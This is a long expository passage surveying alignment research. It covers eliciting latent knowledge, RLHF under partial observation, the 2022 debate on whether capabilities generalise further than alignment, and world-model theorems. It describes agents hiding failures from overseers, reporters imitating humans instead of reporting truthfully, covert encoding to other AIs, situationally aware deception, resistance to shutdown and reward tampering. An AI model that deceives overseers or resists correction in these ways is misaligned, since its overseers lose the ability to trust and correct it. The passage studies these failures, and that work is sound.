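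The direct translator and the human simulator fit correctly labelled training data equally well, but mistakes in the labels favour the simulator, which is the wrong one. Suppose the training set has a thousand questions and the camera fooled the people answering ten of them. The direct translator disagrees with the labels on those ten, while a perfect human simulator matches all thousand because it reproduces the process that produced them.

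Christiano and colleagues considered improving the labels by having the vault's operator answer the questions, since that person knows more than someone watching a screen, or by having AI assistants help people investigate what had happened. Either change would expose a reporter that imitated the original, less informed person. But a reporter could imitate the better-informed person instead, and would still repeat that person's mistakes. When the Alignment Research Center opened a contest for solutions in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it suspected that better data alone would not be enough, and that training would probably have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

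A penalty on complex reporters favours translation only if translating the predictor's knowledge is simpler than simulating a person, and it may not be. The predictor may organise the world in ways that have no simple counterpart in human concepts, a difficulty known as ontology mismatch. If its model of the vault is much larger than a person's, the human simulator could be the simpler reporter, and the penalty would then select it. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, identifies this mapping between the AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

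The contest drew 197 proposals, and the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* grouped most of them by how they might fail. One group would reward a reporter for answering differently in situations that look identical on camera, as a direct translator would. A human simulator could also earn this reward by using details of the predictor's state to choose randomly among the explanations a person would consider possible. Another group would reward answers that help a second AI with some task, since true answers should be useful. But the reporter could instead encode information for the second AI in its choice of words.

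A third approach would penalise answers that change abruptly when the situation barely changes. Imagine a series of thefts in which the thief's screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator reports a theft every time. The human simulator reports a theft until the screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch, then abruptly changes its answer, although hardly anything in the vault has changed. But a small change in the predictor's internal state may represent a large change in the world, just as adding "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, so the direct translator's answers might jump even more than the human simulator's.

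The Alignment Research Center wanted a method that works in the worst case, so its researchers rejected a proposal if they could describe a plausible situation that defeated it. They acknowledged that such situations may or may not arise in practice. Their counterexamples therefore show that a trained reporter could answer the training questions well and still be a human simulator, but not that this would usually happen. Later experimenters tested how far real models' reports depart from what the models have represented.

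### When the overseer judges by appearances

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an agent is rewarded by a person who can see only part of what it did. The predictor in the vault example, by contrast, isn't trained to please anyone. The paper analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers of ChatGPT, Claude and many other assistants have used. In its simple form, a person compares two examples of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. Developers fit a reward function to many such choices, then train the agent to maximise it.

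In the model, a run of the agent's behaviour is a sequence of states *s* with a true return G(*s*), the total reward the person would give it if they saw everything. The person sees only a sequence of observations *o*, forms a belief about which states could have produced it, and judges the run by its expected return under that belief. When comparing two runs, the person is more likely to pick the one with the higher expected return, and the probability rises with the difference. Standard RLHF assumes that the person saw everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns the apparent return G_obs(*s*), which is how good the run looks to the person, up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. Training then favours the policy whose runs look best on average.

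The gap between the two returns can go either way. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse than it is, or zero. Lang and colleagues used the averages of these errors to define two kinds of failure, each relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy, and it looks better.
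- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy, and it has a lower true return.

Lang and colleagues compare overjustification, the less familiar of the two, to a doctoral student's weekly hour with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and use the rest to plan. Spending the whole hour on last week's work gives the adviser a more accurate picture of it but leaves the student without a plan for the next week.

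Their main theorem compares a truly best policy with one that looks best. Suppose that neither policy is best in both senses, and that a given state always produces the same observation. Then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one.

For any policy, the average apparent return minus the average true return equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. This difference is larger for the best-looking policy than for the truly best one, because the best-looking policy appears better but is actually worse. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error. Deceptive inflation is when a policy looks better and has a higher overestimation error, and overjustification is when a policy is worse and has a lower underestimation error.

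The theorem doesn't show that the two policies will differ in any given case. It doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone, so it covers selected policies as well as planners. Lang and colleagues assume that the person calculates expected returns. They admit this is unrealistic, but expect that real people's errors could make the problems at least as bad. They also assume that the person doesn't know exactly how the policy behaves. A perfect reasoner who did know would get its average return right, even without seeing its behaviour. The model assumes that the agent sees the full state, so the theorem doesn't show whether reward would have led the agent to acquire that information.

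In one of their examples, an agent installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, which lets programs use the card for calculation. A person judges the agent from a log. Installing the drivers is worth 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also make the CUDA command discard error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The person dislikes hidden failures, and in the version used here a hidden failure subtracts a further 1.

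If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA and hidden a failure. Let *h* be the probability that the person gives to a hidden failure. Such a log looks worth 1 − 6*h* to them. Lang and colleagues tested two cases, one with an even chance of success and *h* = 0.5, and one with a 10% chance of success and *h* = 0.9. Their formulas give these average returns:

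| What the agent does | True return (50% success, *h* = 0.5) | Apparent return | True return (10% success, *h* = 0.9) | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Also tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Also tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case the agent should try CUDA openly, but hiding the errors looks better to the person, so RLHF selects for hiding them. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5. For the incentive to hide errors to disappear, the person would have to be more than five-sixths sure that such a log hid a failure. Lang and colleagues also trained agents on the choices of a simulated person, and the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the theory predicted.

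In the second case the person is suspicious enough, but the agent still behaves badly. CUDA will probably fail to install, so the agent should stop after the drivers. But stopping looks to the person like a hidden failure, so the agent earns more reward by attempting the installation in full view. This wasted effort to show that nothing is concealed is called overjustification. Lang and colleagues showed that when the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the right policy.

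The agent that hides errors adds the instruction before it knows whether the installation will fail, and it never has to find out. It can keep the person from learning about a failure that it doesn't know about itself, much like the inspecting agent that can't tell a hidden fault from a sound product. So an agent can be rewarded for a misleading log without concealing anything it knows.

### Policies that understand their training

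In these examples, the agent's options are simple and the overseer's blind spot is fixed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) considers more capable policies that have some information about how people train and judge them. It starts from reward hacking, which means getting high reward by exploiting mismatches between the reward and what the designers wanted. In one case it cites, people trained a simulated claw to grasp a ball by judging video of its attempts. The policy learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, so that the claw appeared to be holding the ball.

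The claw's policy presumably didn't know anyone was watching. Ngo and colleagues expect later policies to have situational awareness, the ability to apply knowledge about themselves and their circumstances when choosing actions. This includes knowing what behaviour supervisors want, how developers probably train the system, and what its limits are. Training rewards such knowledge for reasons unrelated to deception, because it helps with ordinary work. A policy gives better answers if it can judge how likely it is to be right, and it serves people better if it understands what they usually want.

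The same knowledge would let a policy behave well in most situations and exploit errors in the reward only where it predicts nobody will notice. It might agree with a supervisor's stated opinion whether or not that opinion is true, or tell only lies that the available tools for inspecting networks can't detect. Ngo and colleagues argue that punishing the bad behaviour supervisors catch may then teach the policy which behaviour they miss, and that supervisors would find it hard to tell this from real improvement.

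The argument depends on what the policy knows, as the reporting example shows. Suppose the overseer raises the chance of checking for visible faults from 50% to 60%. An agent that recognises faults but can't tell visible from hidden ones then expects a check with a probability of about 0.23, so it now does best to admit every fault. An agent that can tell them apart goes on denying the hidden ones and still earns 0.85. On this argument, reward gives the second agent a strong reason to model its overseer accurately, as Turner's claim would predict, and that accurate model makes its reports less reliable.

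*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue on an online forum, similarly argues that selection can produce deception without planning. People discourage only the misrepresentations they catch, so training can turn accidental ones into increasingly sophisticated deception. Ngo and colleagues cite a biological analogue, in which digital organisms evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated, stop their unwanted behaviour, and resume it afterwards.

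The dialogue also gives a reason to doubt the worst conclusions. Much of what looks good to people is good, so training reinforces both looking good and being good, and the system may come to aim partly at being good. Neither source measures how much training reinforces each. Ngo and colleagues describe their paper as mainly a conceptual analysis of existing findings. They show how reward could favour well-informed deception, but not how often it does.

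### Giving the overseer a better view

One objection to all these arguments is that overseers can improve a poor view by checking more often, keeping better logs and installing more cameras.

This works very well in the reporting example. If the overseer raises the chance of checking for hidden faults from 5% to 25%, denying a hidden fault loses the agent 0.25 on average. An honest agent that recognises every fault still earns 0.70, which is now the highest reward available. An agent that never looks earns 0.50, and one that recognises only visible faults earns 0.65. Better checking therefore makes honesty the most rewarding policy and gives the agent a reason to learn about hidden faults, which it previously had no use for. A heavier penalty could have a similar effect. With checks for hidden faults at 5%, though, the agent would have to lose more than 19 each time the overseer caught it,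 and no penalty works for a fault that the overseer can never find.

A full view also solves the problem in Lang and colleagues' model. If the person sees everything, their comparisons determine the true return of every run up to a constant, which is enough to determine the best policy. In the CUDA example, it would be enough for the log to also record the agent's commands, which would show whether the agent had tried to install CUDA and whether it had discarded the errors. The person could then tell every possible run apart, so hiding errors would no longer increase the agent's reward.

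Developers who can't improve the person's view might correct for it by telling the learning system what the person can see and what they would infer from it. Lang and colleagues showed that the person's choices then determine the true return up to a constant and a remainder they call the ambiguity. No number of comparisons can detect a change to the returns that averages to zero, under the person's beliefs, for every possible observation. The ambiguity consists of all such changes that some reward function could produce.

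The CUDA example has this kind of ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages, so the person's choices reveal only the average value of the two outcomes. Both are actually worth 10. But if the person thinks them equally likely, their choices are equally consistent with values of −80 for success with error messages shown and 100 for success with error messages discarded. A learning system that inferred those values would train the agent to discard error messages, even though it had a correct model of the person's beliefs.

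A second example has no ambiguity. An agent installs Python and then has an even chance of installing NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default a success leaves no message, but the agent can ask for a long log that the person would rather not read. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, the person may think that the agent installed it quietly or that it skipped the job. If the person gives quiet success a probability above 0.3, an agent trained with standard RLHF skips the installation and gets credit for it anyway. Below 0.3, the agent produces the unwanted log. When Lang and colleagues gave the learning system the person's actual beliefs, it chose the quiet installation, which is the right policy, whether the person was trusting or suspicious.

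They tested four cases across the two examples, and accounting for the person's limited view led to the best policy in three of them. In the fourth, the CUDA case with an even chance of success, the agent kept hiding errors. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicted ambiguity in that case too.

Accounting for the person's view also requires knowing what they believe. Lang and colleagues proved that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. But beliefs differ between people, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complicated computer system. Lang and colleagues suggested modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach further.

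They also suggest letting the person question the agent about what happened. This would avoid having to model the person's beliefs, but it would require getting true answers from the agent, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under oversight of varying quality, giving it the quality as an input, and then asking for the behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator. For this to work, the model must have learned what oversight better than any used in training would find.

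A better view helps more with some kinds of concealment than others. Recording commands exposes discarded error messages because developers know what is missing from the log and can understand it once they see it. Overseers have neither advantage in the Alignment Research Center's hardest cases, where the predictor predicts that somebody will disconnect the cameras and controls from the vault and replace them with a convincing simulation. Nothing the overseers do afterwards reveals the change, and the steps leading up to it bear no resemblance that a person could recognise to the kinds of tampering overseers have caught.

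## The 2022 debate on whether capabilities generalise further than alignment

If overseers see only part of what an agent does, their ratings can't correct everything that is wrong with it. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that this matters far more for an agent's goals than for its beliefs, because an agent with false beliefs makes mistakes whether or not anyone is watching, and those mistakes help to correct the beliefs. Turner had said something similar in 2019 to set aside a novice's worry, but Yudkowsky and Soares used it as a premise in an argument that advanced AI is likely to be dangerous.

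In this debate, an agent's capabilities are its skills at understanding the world and getting things done, so they include modelling the world accurately. An agent is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers intended. Capabilities or alignment generalise if they persist in situations unlike those in training.

### From accurate beliefs to wrong goals

Yudkowsky gave the argument in item 21 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. With a premise borrowed from the next item, it runs roughly as follows:

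1. Questions about what the world is like, and how to find out, have something close to a single set of right answers.
2. An agent with wrong answers makes wrong predictions. Training penalises these and adjusts the network, and the adjustment fits easily with whatever the network already predicts correctly.
3. A fairly simple core of methods for thinking and finding things out works in every domain. An agent that picks them up in training can use them elsewhere.
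4. Goals have no single right answer. Many different goals are coherent, and an agent could reflect on any of them and keep it.
5. An agent with a wrong goal may do everything its developers want in training, in which case nothing penalises the goal.
6. So once an agent's skills carry over to situations far from its training, its grasp of the world will carry over too, but the intended goal probably won't.

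An example that Turner used for another purpose shows how a wrong goal can go uncorrected. An agent gets reward only if it reaches a certain place, which is always marked by the only red object in the environment. Training then selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for reaching the right place. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when somebody puts a red object somewhere else. By contrast, a false belief about where the red object was would have reduced the agent's reward from the start of training.

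Other items in Yudkowsky's list give further reasons to doubt that training will produce the intended goal. Human raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best predictor of their ratings also predicts those errors. (The human simulator has the same advantage over the direct translator when training labels contain mistakes.) An agent can also obtain high ratings by deceiving the raters or replacing them. Training may therefore sometimes penalise the intended goal, as well as failing to penalise wrong ones.

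In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) imagined a company that trains an AI in many video games and simulations. The company trains it not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, and to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for being shut down. Both lessons seem to work. Then the AI becomes much more capable and starts to master subjects far outside its training, a change Soares called the "sharp left turn". He predicted that the AI would still avoid wishful thinking but start to resist being shut down.

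Soares expected an AI's training in accurate thinking to hold up better than its training to accept shutdown, because many kinds of training teach the same methods of accurate thinking, and these help with any goal. Staying in operation also helps with almost any goal, so an AI that thinks more clearly has more reason to stop accepting shutdown. He argued that training pushes AI systems towards accurate and effective thought but does not determine what they use it for.

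Both men supported the argument with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it gave them a liking for food and sex rather than a wish to spread their genes. Once people could reason abstractly, their skills took them to the Moon and they invented contraception. Yudkowsky considers this the only known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence. Turner answered that there are billions of other cases, since each person's values form during their life as the brain learns from reward. He argued that this learning resembles AI training more than natural selection does.

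The second premise is closest to Turner's 2019 claim, and its strength depends on the kind of training. Yudkowsky wrote about predictive losses, which penalise every error a network makes when it learns to predict video or text. A network that learns only from reward loses reward for a false belief only if the belief leads it to a worse action, and the work on value equivalence showed that many false beliefs never do. When an overseer sets the reward, some true beliefs may also reduce it.

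### Kumar's list, and what feedback corrects

In June 2022 the alignment researcher Ramana Kumar noted that Yudkowsky and Soares had not argued for their conclusion in much detail, so he collected the arguments he could find or devise, nine in favour and seven against. Several on each side concern how hard it is to train an agent to be competent, or how much effort companies will put into safety. Two pairs of arguments directly concern world models.

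The first pair of arguments is about feedback. Kumar's argument for the conclusion is that the world corrects bad beliefs and predictions more consistently than any training process corrects bad goals. His argument against it is that developers also train models on data about people's preferences, and this training penalises bad behaviour just as training on other data penalises bad predictions. Developers put a lot of work into these preference data and could use AI to produce more, perhaps enough to keep even a superhuman system in check.

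Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the loss function "hits back" and alignment does not. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss function, which for an agent trained on reward is in effect the reward with its sign reversed. Preference data do change the model, but they push it towards whatever scores well, including deception if deceiving a rater scores well.

Kumar's other pair of arguments is about how much an agent has to learn. A few relatively simple laws govern how the world works, and nobody has found comparable laws for what people value, which suggests that the world is easier to learn. The opposing argument is that an agent with a good world model may already represent what people value, so training only needs to add a pointer that picks out that part of the model as the goal. Kumar's example was that training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while training it further to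 write summaries cost only thousands.

Pointing an agent to a goal that its world model already represents could take little information. Suppose the model contains about a million concepts that could serve as a goal. Choosing one takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If each human judgement ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 20 judgements would be enough.

A human judgement can distinguish two candidate targets only if they disagree about it. If "what people value" and "what raters approve of" disagree in one case in a thousand, a random set of a thousand judgements has a 37% chance of containing no such case. Any such case it does contain will favour "what raters approve of", because the two targets disagree only where the raters are mistaken. More judgements of the same quality would therefore make the agent more likely to learn the wrong target. An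 accurate world model makes it easier to point the agent at a target, but it also represents the raters' mistakes, so the agent can be pointed at the wrong target.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, commented that Kumar had left out the main argument. Developers might use human approval as the feedback and plan to repair it when it fails, but they would still have to notice the failures. Whatever they use to notice them is the real feedback signal, and Wentworth thought it would be flawed too, since people often can't tell what went wrong even in hindsight. He saw no such difficulty for capabilities, because feedback on almost any complex task selects for them.

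Another commenter suggested training AI systems to help people judge, for example by having them argue for and against an answer in front of a human. Wentworth replied that people would also have to judge whether the help was good, and that in nearly every case, helping them avoid being fooled would have to be easier than fooling them. The commenter thought human judgement was more dependable than Wentworth did, because people are probably inconsistent mainly in borderline cases, and anyone who understood a plan that would kill them would reliably object to it.

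Wentworth's point about capabilities fits the earlier example in which an overseer's uneven checks rewarded both accurate knowledge and false reports. But not every reward favours accuracy on every subject, because an overseer who rarely checked anything gave the agent no reason to look at the products.

### If trained agents do not pursue reward

Turner took part in this debate too, but by then he had rejected the way of thinking behind his own remark of 2019. In an essay of July 2022 he argued that reward is not what trained agents aim at. He was writing about policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms that adjust a policy directly. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, each update changes the network's weights θ as follows:

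θ ← θ + α R ∇_θ log π_θ(*a* | *s*).

Here *s* is what the agent observed, *a* is the action it took, and π_θ(*a* | *s*) is the probability its policy gave that action. The last factor, which begins with ∇, is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. R is the reward that followed, and α sets the overall step size. Reward therefore determines how far the weights move in a direction set by what the agent did. The network does not need to receive reward as an input or represent it anywhere.

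Turner's example was a robot that gets reward when it puts rubbish in a bin. Its network is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens the computations that led it to recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later learn that a button controls its reward. Turner saw no reason for it to press the button, because its training hasn't strengthened a tendency to seek reward itself. If it has come to want rubbish in bins, it has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to want something else.

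Turner answered two common objections. The first is that some theorems prove reinforcement learning converges to the policy with the highest reward. He replied that their conditions require far more exploration than an agent in the real world could survive. The second is that training selects agents for reward and must therefore produce agents that want it. He gave human evolution as a counterexample.

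He later added a note at the top of his 2019 post on *Human Compatible*, warning that the post treats reward functions as if they specified goals, which he now considers a serious misconception. He explains that in many cases reward does not give an agent incentives and is closer to a setting for how much the agent learns from each piece of data. He does not mention the passage on world models, but that passage relied on the idea that the machine "is incentivized" to predict well.

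The update rule shows what can replace that idea. Suppose some weights serve only to make a prediction that never affects the agent's choice of action. Changing them would not change π_θ(*a* | *s*), so their part of the update is zero and reward never adjusts them. Now suppose the prediction does affect the action, but every action earns the same reward R. The average update is then

R Σₐ π_θ(*a* | *s*) ∇_θ log π_θ(*a* | *s*) = R ∇_θ Σₐ π_θ(*a* | *s*) = 0,

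because the probabilities always add up to 1. On average, reward improves a prediction only where the prediction changes the action and the action changes the reward.

So the claim that the agent wants accuracy becomes the weaker claim that training keeps circuits (parts of the network that carry out some computation) that predict well where prediction changed reward. Suppose a delivery robot is rewarded for speed and can use either a tunnel that floods after rain or a bridge that ices over in frost. If it trains only in summer, reward will improve its predictions of rain but not of ice. An agent that planned to obtain reward might realise that winter was coming and learn about ice beforehand. The trained robot will do so only if training happened to give it a general habit of preparing for new conditions.

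Good predictions in training may also come from methods that fail elsewhere. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new data. The robot might predict rain from clouds or from a sign that the tunnel's staff put out on wet days, and it would earn the same reward in training either way.

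The stronger version of the claim can still be true of some trained agents. If the rubbish-collecting robot makes plans and wants rubbish in bins, it benefits from knowing where the rubbish is. Good's theorem then applies with the robot's goal in place of reward. Turner's 2019 conclusion holds for such an agent, though not for the reason he gave, and it requires the further assumption that training has produced an agent that plans towards a goal. The agent would care about an overseer's disapproval only as far as it affected that goal, for instance because people who disapproved might retrain the robot or switch it off.

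The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites Gwern Branwen, who argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner had always made an exception for AIXI, and he has since withdrawn one of his 2022 arguments, which assumed that an agent would acquire other aims before it learned what reward was. A language model has already been trained on text about reward by the time reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen a tendency to seek it. Turner now thinks this is more likely than he did in 2022.

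As evidence for his view, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged a version of Claude to alter its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner distinguishes this from finding unintended ways to complete a task, which models often do, for example by writing a program that contains the answers to its tests. The low figure fits his prediction for that model, though he concedes that nobody can reliably test why an AI acted as it did.

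### Later positions

Beren Millidge argued in 2024, against Yudkowsky and Soares, that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities. He started from a passing remark in a paper on RLHF that the network which scores answers usually generalises better than the one which writes them. The scoring network is often a small addition to a large model and takes little effort to train. He also argued that judging is easier than doing, since checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. People also write about their values constantly, so a model that learns to predict text learns about those values too.

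This last argument extends the claim about world models to ethics, because what people value is one more fact about the world for the model to learn. It supports Kumar's point about pointers and gives good reason to expect capable systems to understand what people want, but it is much weaker evidence that they will act on that understanding. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* treats the remaining difficulty as making sure that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check. Millidge acknowledged part of this gap, noting that a capable policy trained hard against a weaker scoring network could find answers that the network wrongly scores highly.

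Steven Byrnes reviewed the dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) and concluded that the two sides imagine different amounts of human supervision. He agreed with the optimists that preferences can reach further than abilities. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is against making one, and an AI could learn that preference from him. If people supervise an AI closely, they can also tell it what they think of each new option as it comes up. The pessimists imagine an AI that keeps making discoveries on its own, each of which creates options that nobody considered during training. Byrnes leaned towards pessimism and doubted that the AI's motives would survive many rounds of this.

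Byrnes divides discovery into producing ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them. He also qualifies the premise that the world corrects false beliefs. Experiments can select good ideas, but so can what he calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas fit together and are plausible. Mathematicians developed nearly all of their subject without software to check their proofs. In moral philosophy, military strategy or running a business, decisive tests are rare or come too late, so an agent's accuracy depends heavily on its discernment. When he wrote the review, Byrnes thought that public AI models could not lastingly select ideas, because what they worked out in one conversation did not carry over to the next.

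A recent forum post, written at the AI company Goodfire, defends the pessimistic view by examining how errors get corrected. In its example, a model has picked up a habit from a quirk in its training data, where answers to problems with logarithms usually start with a 2. When the model later uses such an answer to simulate a bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, so it looks for the cause, finds the bad logarithm and stops relying on the habit. The post contrasts this with a model that flawed ratings have taught to be nice and also to make people depend on it. That model may notice this about itself, but nothing it is trying to do fails as a result, so it has no particular reason to change.

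The author also argues that capabilities are less vulnerable to careless training than alignment is. If developers mean to train a model on weather records and load the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model will still know more than it did before. A similar mistake in data meant to teach values could teach the wrong values. Even learning to deceive a supervisor can make a model more capable.

Turner's reply to *AGI Ruin* contains a partial answer. He denied that alignment has a special tendency to fail as agents become more capable. If an agent wants its developers to have bananas, it has a reason to keep that goal through later training, because losing it would mean fewer bananas. But an agent would have the same reason to keep a goal that training got slightly wrong, so the argument doesn't remove the asymmetry described in the Goodfire post.

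The logarithm example supports Turner's original claim, since it describes a way for accuracy to improve outside the situations covered in training. But the model corrects its mistake only because the mistake interferes with something it is trying to do and it can see the bad result. It would keep a false belief that never interfered with its plans, or one that interfered in ways it couldn't trace to the belief. The author assumes that a mind has to understand the universe well to achieve an aim in it, but doesn't derive how much of the universe it has to understand, or how well.

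## Proofs that capable agents must encode a world model, 1970 to 2026

Several researchers have tried to prove how much an agent must know about the world to act well in it. Each of their theorems shows that any agent that performs well, in some precise sense, must hold certain information about its surroundings, however its developers built or trained it. If reward selects for good performance, it also selects for that information, so a strong enough theorem would prove much of what Turner claimed in 2019.

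### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", a theorem in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. A regulator keeps some outcome steady while its surroundings change, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a system is in some state S, the regulator takes an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The best regulators make the entropy of Z as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is zero when the outcome never varies. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always take the same action in the same state. Suppose a room ends up warm 60% of the time and cold 40% of the time, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the regulator sometimes warms the room and sometimes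 lets it go cold in the same state, it could instead warm the room every time in that state. If that raises the share of warm outcomes to 70%, the entropy falls to 0.88 bits.

Conant and Ashby called the resulting rule, which assigns an action to each state, a model of the system. But the rule may assign the same action to every state. A regulator that controls the light in a room can keep the shutters closed. The room is dark whatever the weather, so the entropy is zero and the regulator is perfect by this definition, although it contains no information about the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *General agents contain world models* and do not accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports related complaints that Conant and Ashby defined "model" and "goodness" loosely and that their proof does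 not clearly establish the claim in their title.

Researchers in artificial life have also built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, respond with a different theorem, in which an outside observer interprets the system as updating beliefs about its environment. The model is part of the observer's interpretation and may be trivial, which is how they account for systems that seem to have none. This preserves the claim that good regulators have models, but it doesn't help Turner, who needed the agent to hold enough information to predict the results of its actions.

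John Wentworth repaired the theorem in a 2021 post, *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*. His regulator receives some evidence about the system and stores what it needs in memory before it learns which of many possible tasks it must perform. It then has to act using only the memory and the task. Wentworth showed that if the tasks vary enough and the memory contains no unnecessary information, the memory must record the probability of each state of the system given the evidence.

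For example, a caretaker reads a barometer in the morning and leaves a note for the afternoon. If the only afternoon task is to decide whether to close the windows, the note can just read "close them". But the task might also be to decide whether to cancel a garden party, which is worth doing only if the chance of rain is above 80%, or whether to water the plants, which is worth doing only if it is below 30%. As the list of possible tasks grows, the note has to come closer to giving the actual chance of rain. The later theorems also depend on a variety of possible tasks.

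### Agents that adapt to changed surroundings

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, varied the environment and kept the task the same. They describe an environment by a causal model, which is a diagram of causes and effects together with the probability of each effect given its direct causes. One can use such a model to predict the effects of an intervention, such as forcing a variable to take a certain value. An agent adapts to an intervention if its regret afterwards is small, where regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible.

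"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent makes the best choice after every intervention in a large set, its choices determine the complete causal model of everything that influences its reward. If the agent has some regret, meaning it gets less reward than the best choices would give, its choices determine an approximate model. When regret is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and the model may miss some weak causal links. The paper also proves a converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to keep its regret small.

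The proof works by finding the points at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose an agent decides when to harvest a crop. Harvesting early gives a certain reward of 6. Waiting gives 10 if no fungus appears and 0 if it does, so harvesting early is better when the chance of fungus is above 0.4. To find out what the agent has learned about the effect of rain on fungus, a researcher tells it that somebody will soak the field with probability λ, and otherwise treat it so that no fungus can grow. If fungus appears on a soaked field with probability *p*, the overall chance of fungus is λ*p*. An agent that makes the best choice each time will start harvesting early when λ*p* reaches 0.4. If it switches at λ = 0.5, then *p* must be 0.8.

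She can do the same for a field that somebody keeps dry. If the agent waits when the field is certain to be dry, the chance of fungus there is at most 0.4. She therefore sets up a mix in which somebody keeps the field dry with probability λ and otherwise introduces the fungus on purpose. If the agent switches at λ = 0.75, the chance of fungus on a dry field must be 0.2. Together, the two answers show that soaking the field raises the chance of fungus from 0.2 to 0.8. Records showing that wet fields often have fungus would not have established this, because something else might cause both the wetness and the fungus.

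Richens and Everitt tested the method on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables and a choice between two actions. They recovered causal models from the agents' choices and measured how the errors in those models varied with the agents' regret.

The theorem has three restrictions that matter for Turner's claim. First, it covers only variables that influence reward. Second, it has exceptions, which Richens and Everitt show to be extremely rare in a mathematical sense. For example, a variable that increases the spread of a payoff without changing its average may never affect the best choice, so the agent can ignore it. Third, the agent's action must not influence reward by changing the environment. Prediction and classification meet this condition, but most of reinforcement learning does not. A robot that moves a box, for example, changes the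 situation it faces next.

### Goals with many steps

Richens and colleagues removed the last restriction. They consider an environment with a finite number of states. In each state *s* the agent picks an action *a*, and the environment moves to state *s*′ with a fixed probability P_ss′(*a*). The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other.

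Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people apply the term "world model" to learned simulators, video generators and much else, and that even a policy can be viewed as containing one implicitly. Richens and colleagues use the term for an estimate of the transition probabilities P_ss′(*a*) with a known limit on the error. Anyone who has all these probabilities can simulate the environment and work out the results of any plan.

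Their agent takes a goal and everything that has happened so far as inputs, and outputs an action. The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also require several such sub-goals in order, and the number of sub-goals is its depth, *n*. Goals can offer alternatives too. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot has to deal with a faulty machine, either by carrying out a fixed series of repairs, each with the right result, or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm.

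The agent can be imperfect, with a failure rate δ, meaning that for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best policy would achieve some goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time.

The main theorem is that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

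|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

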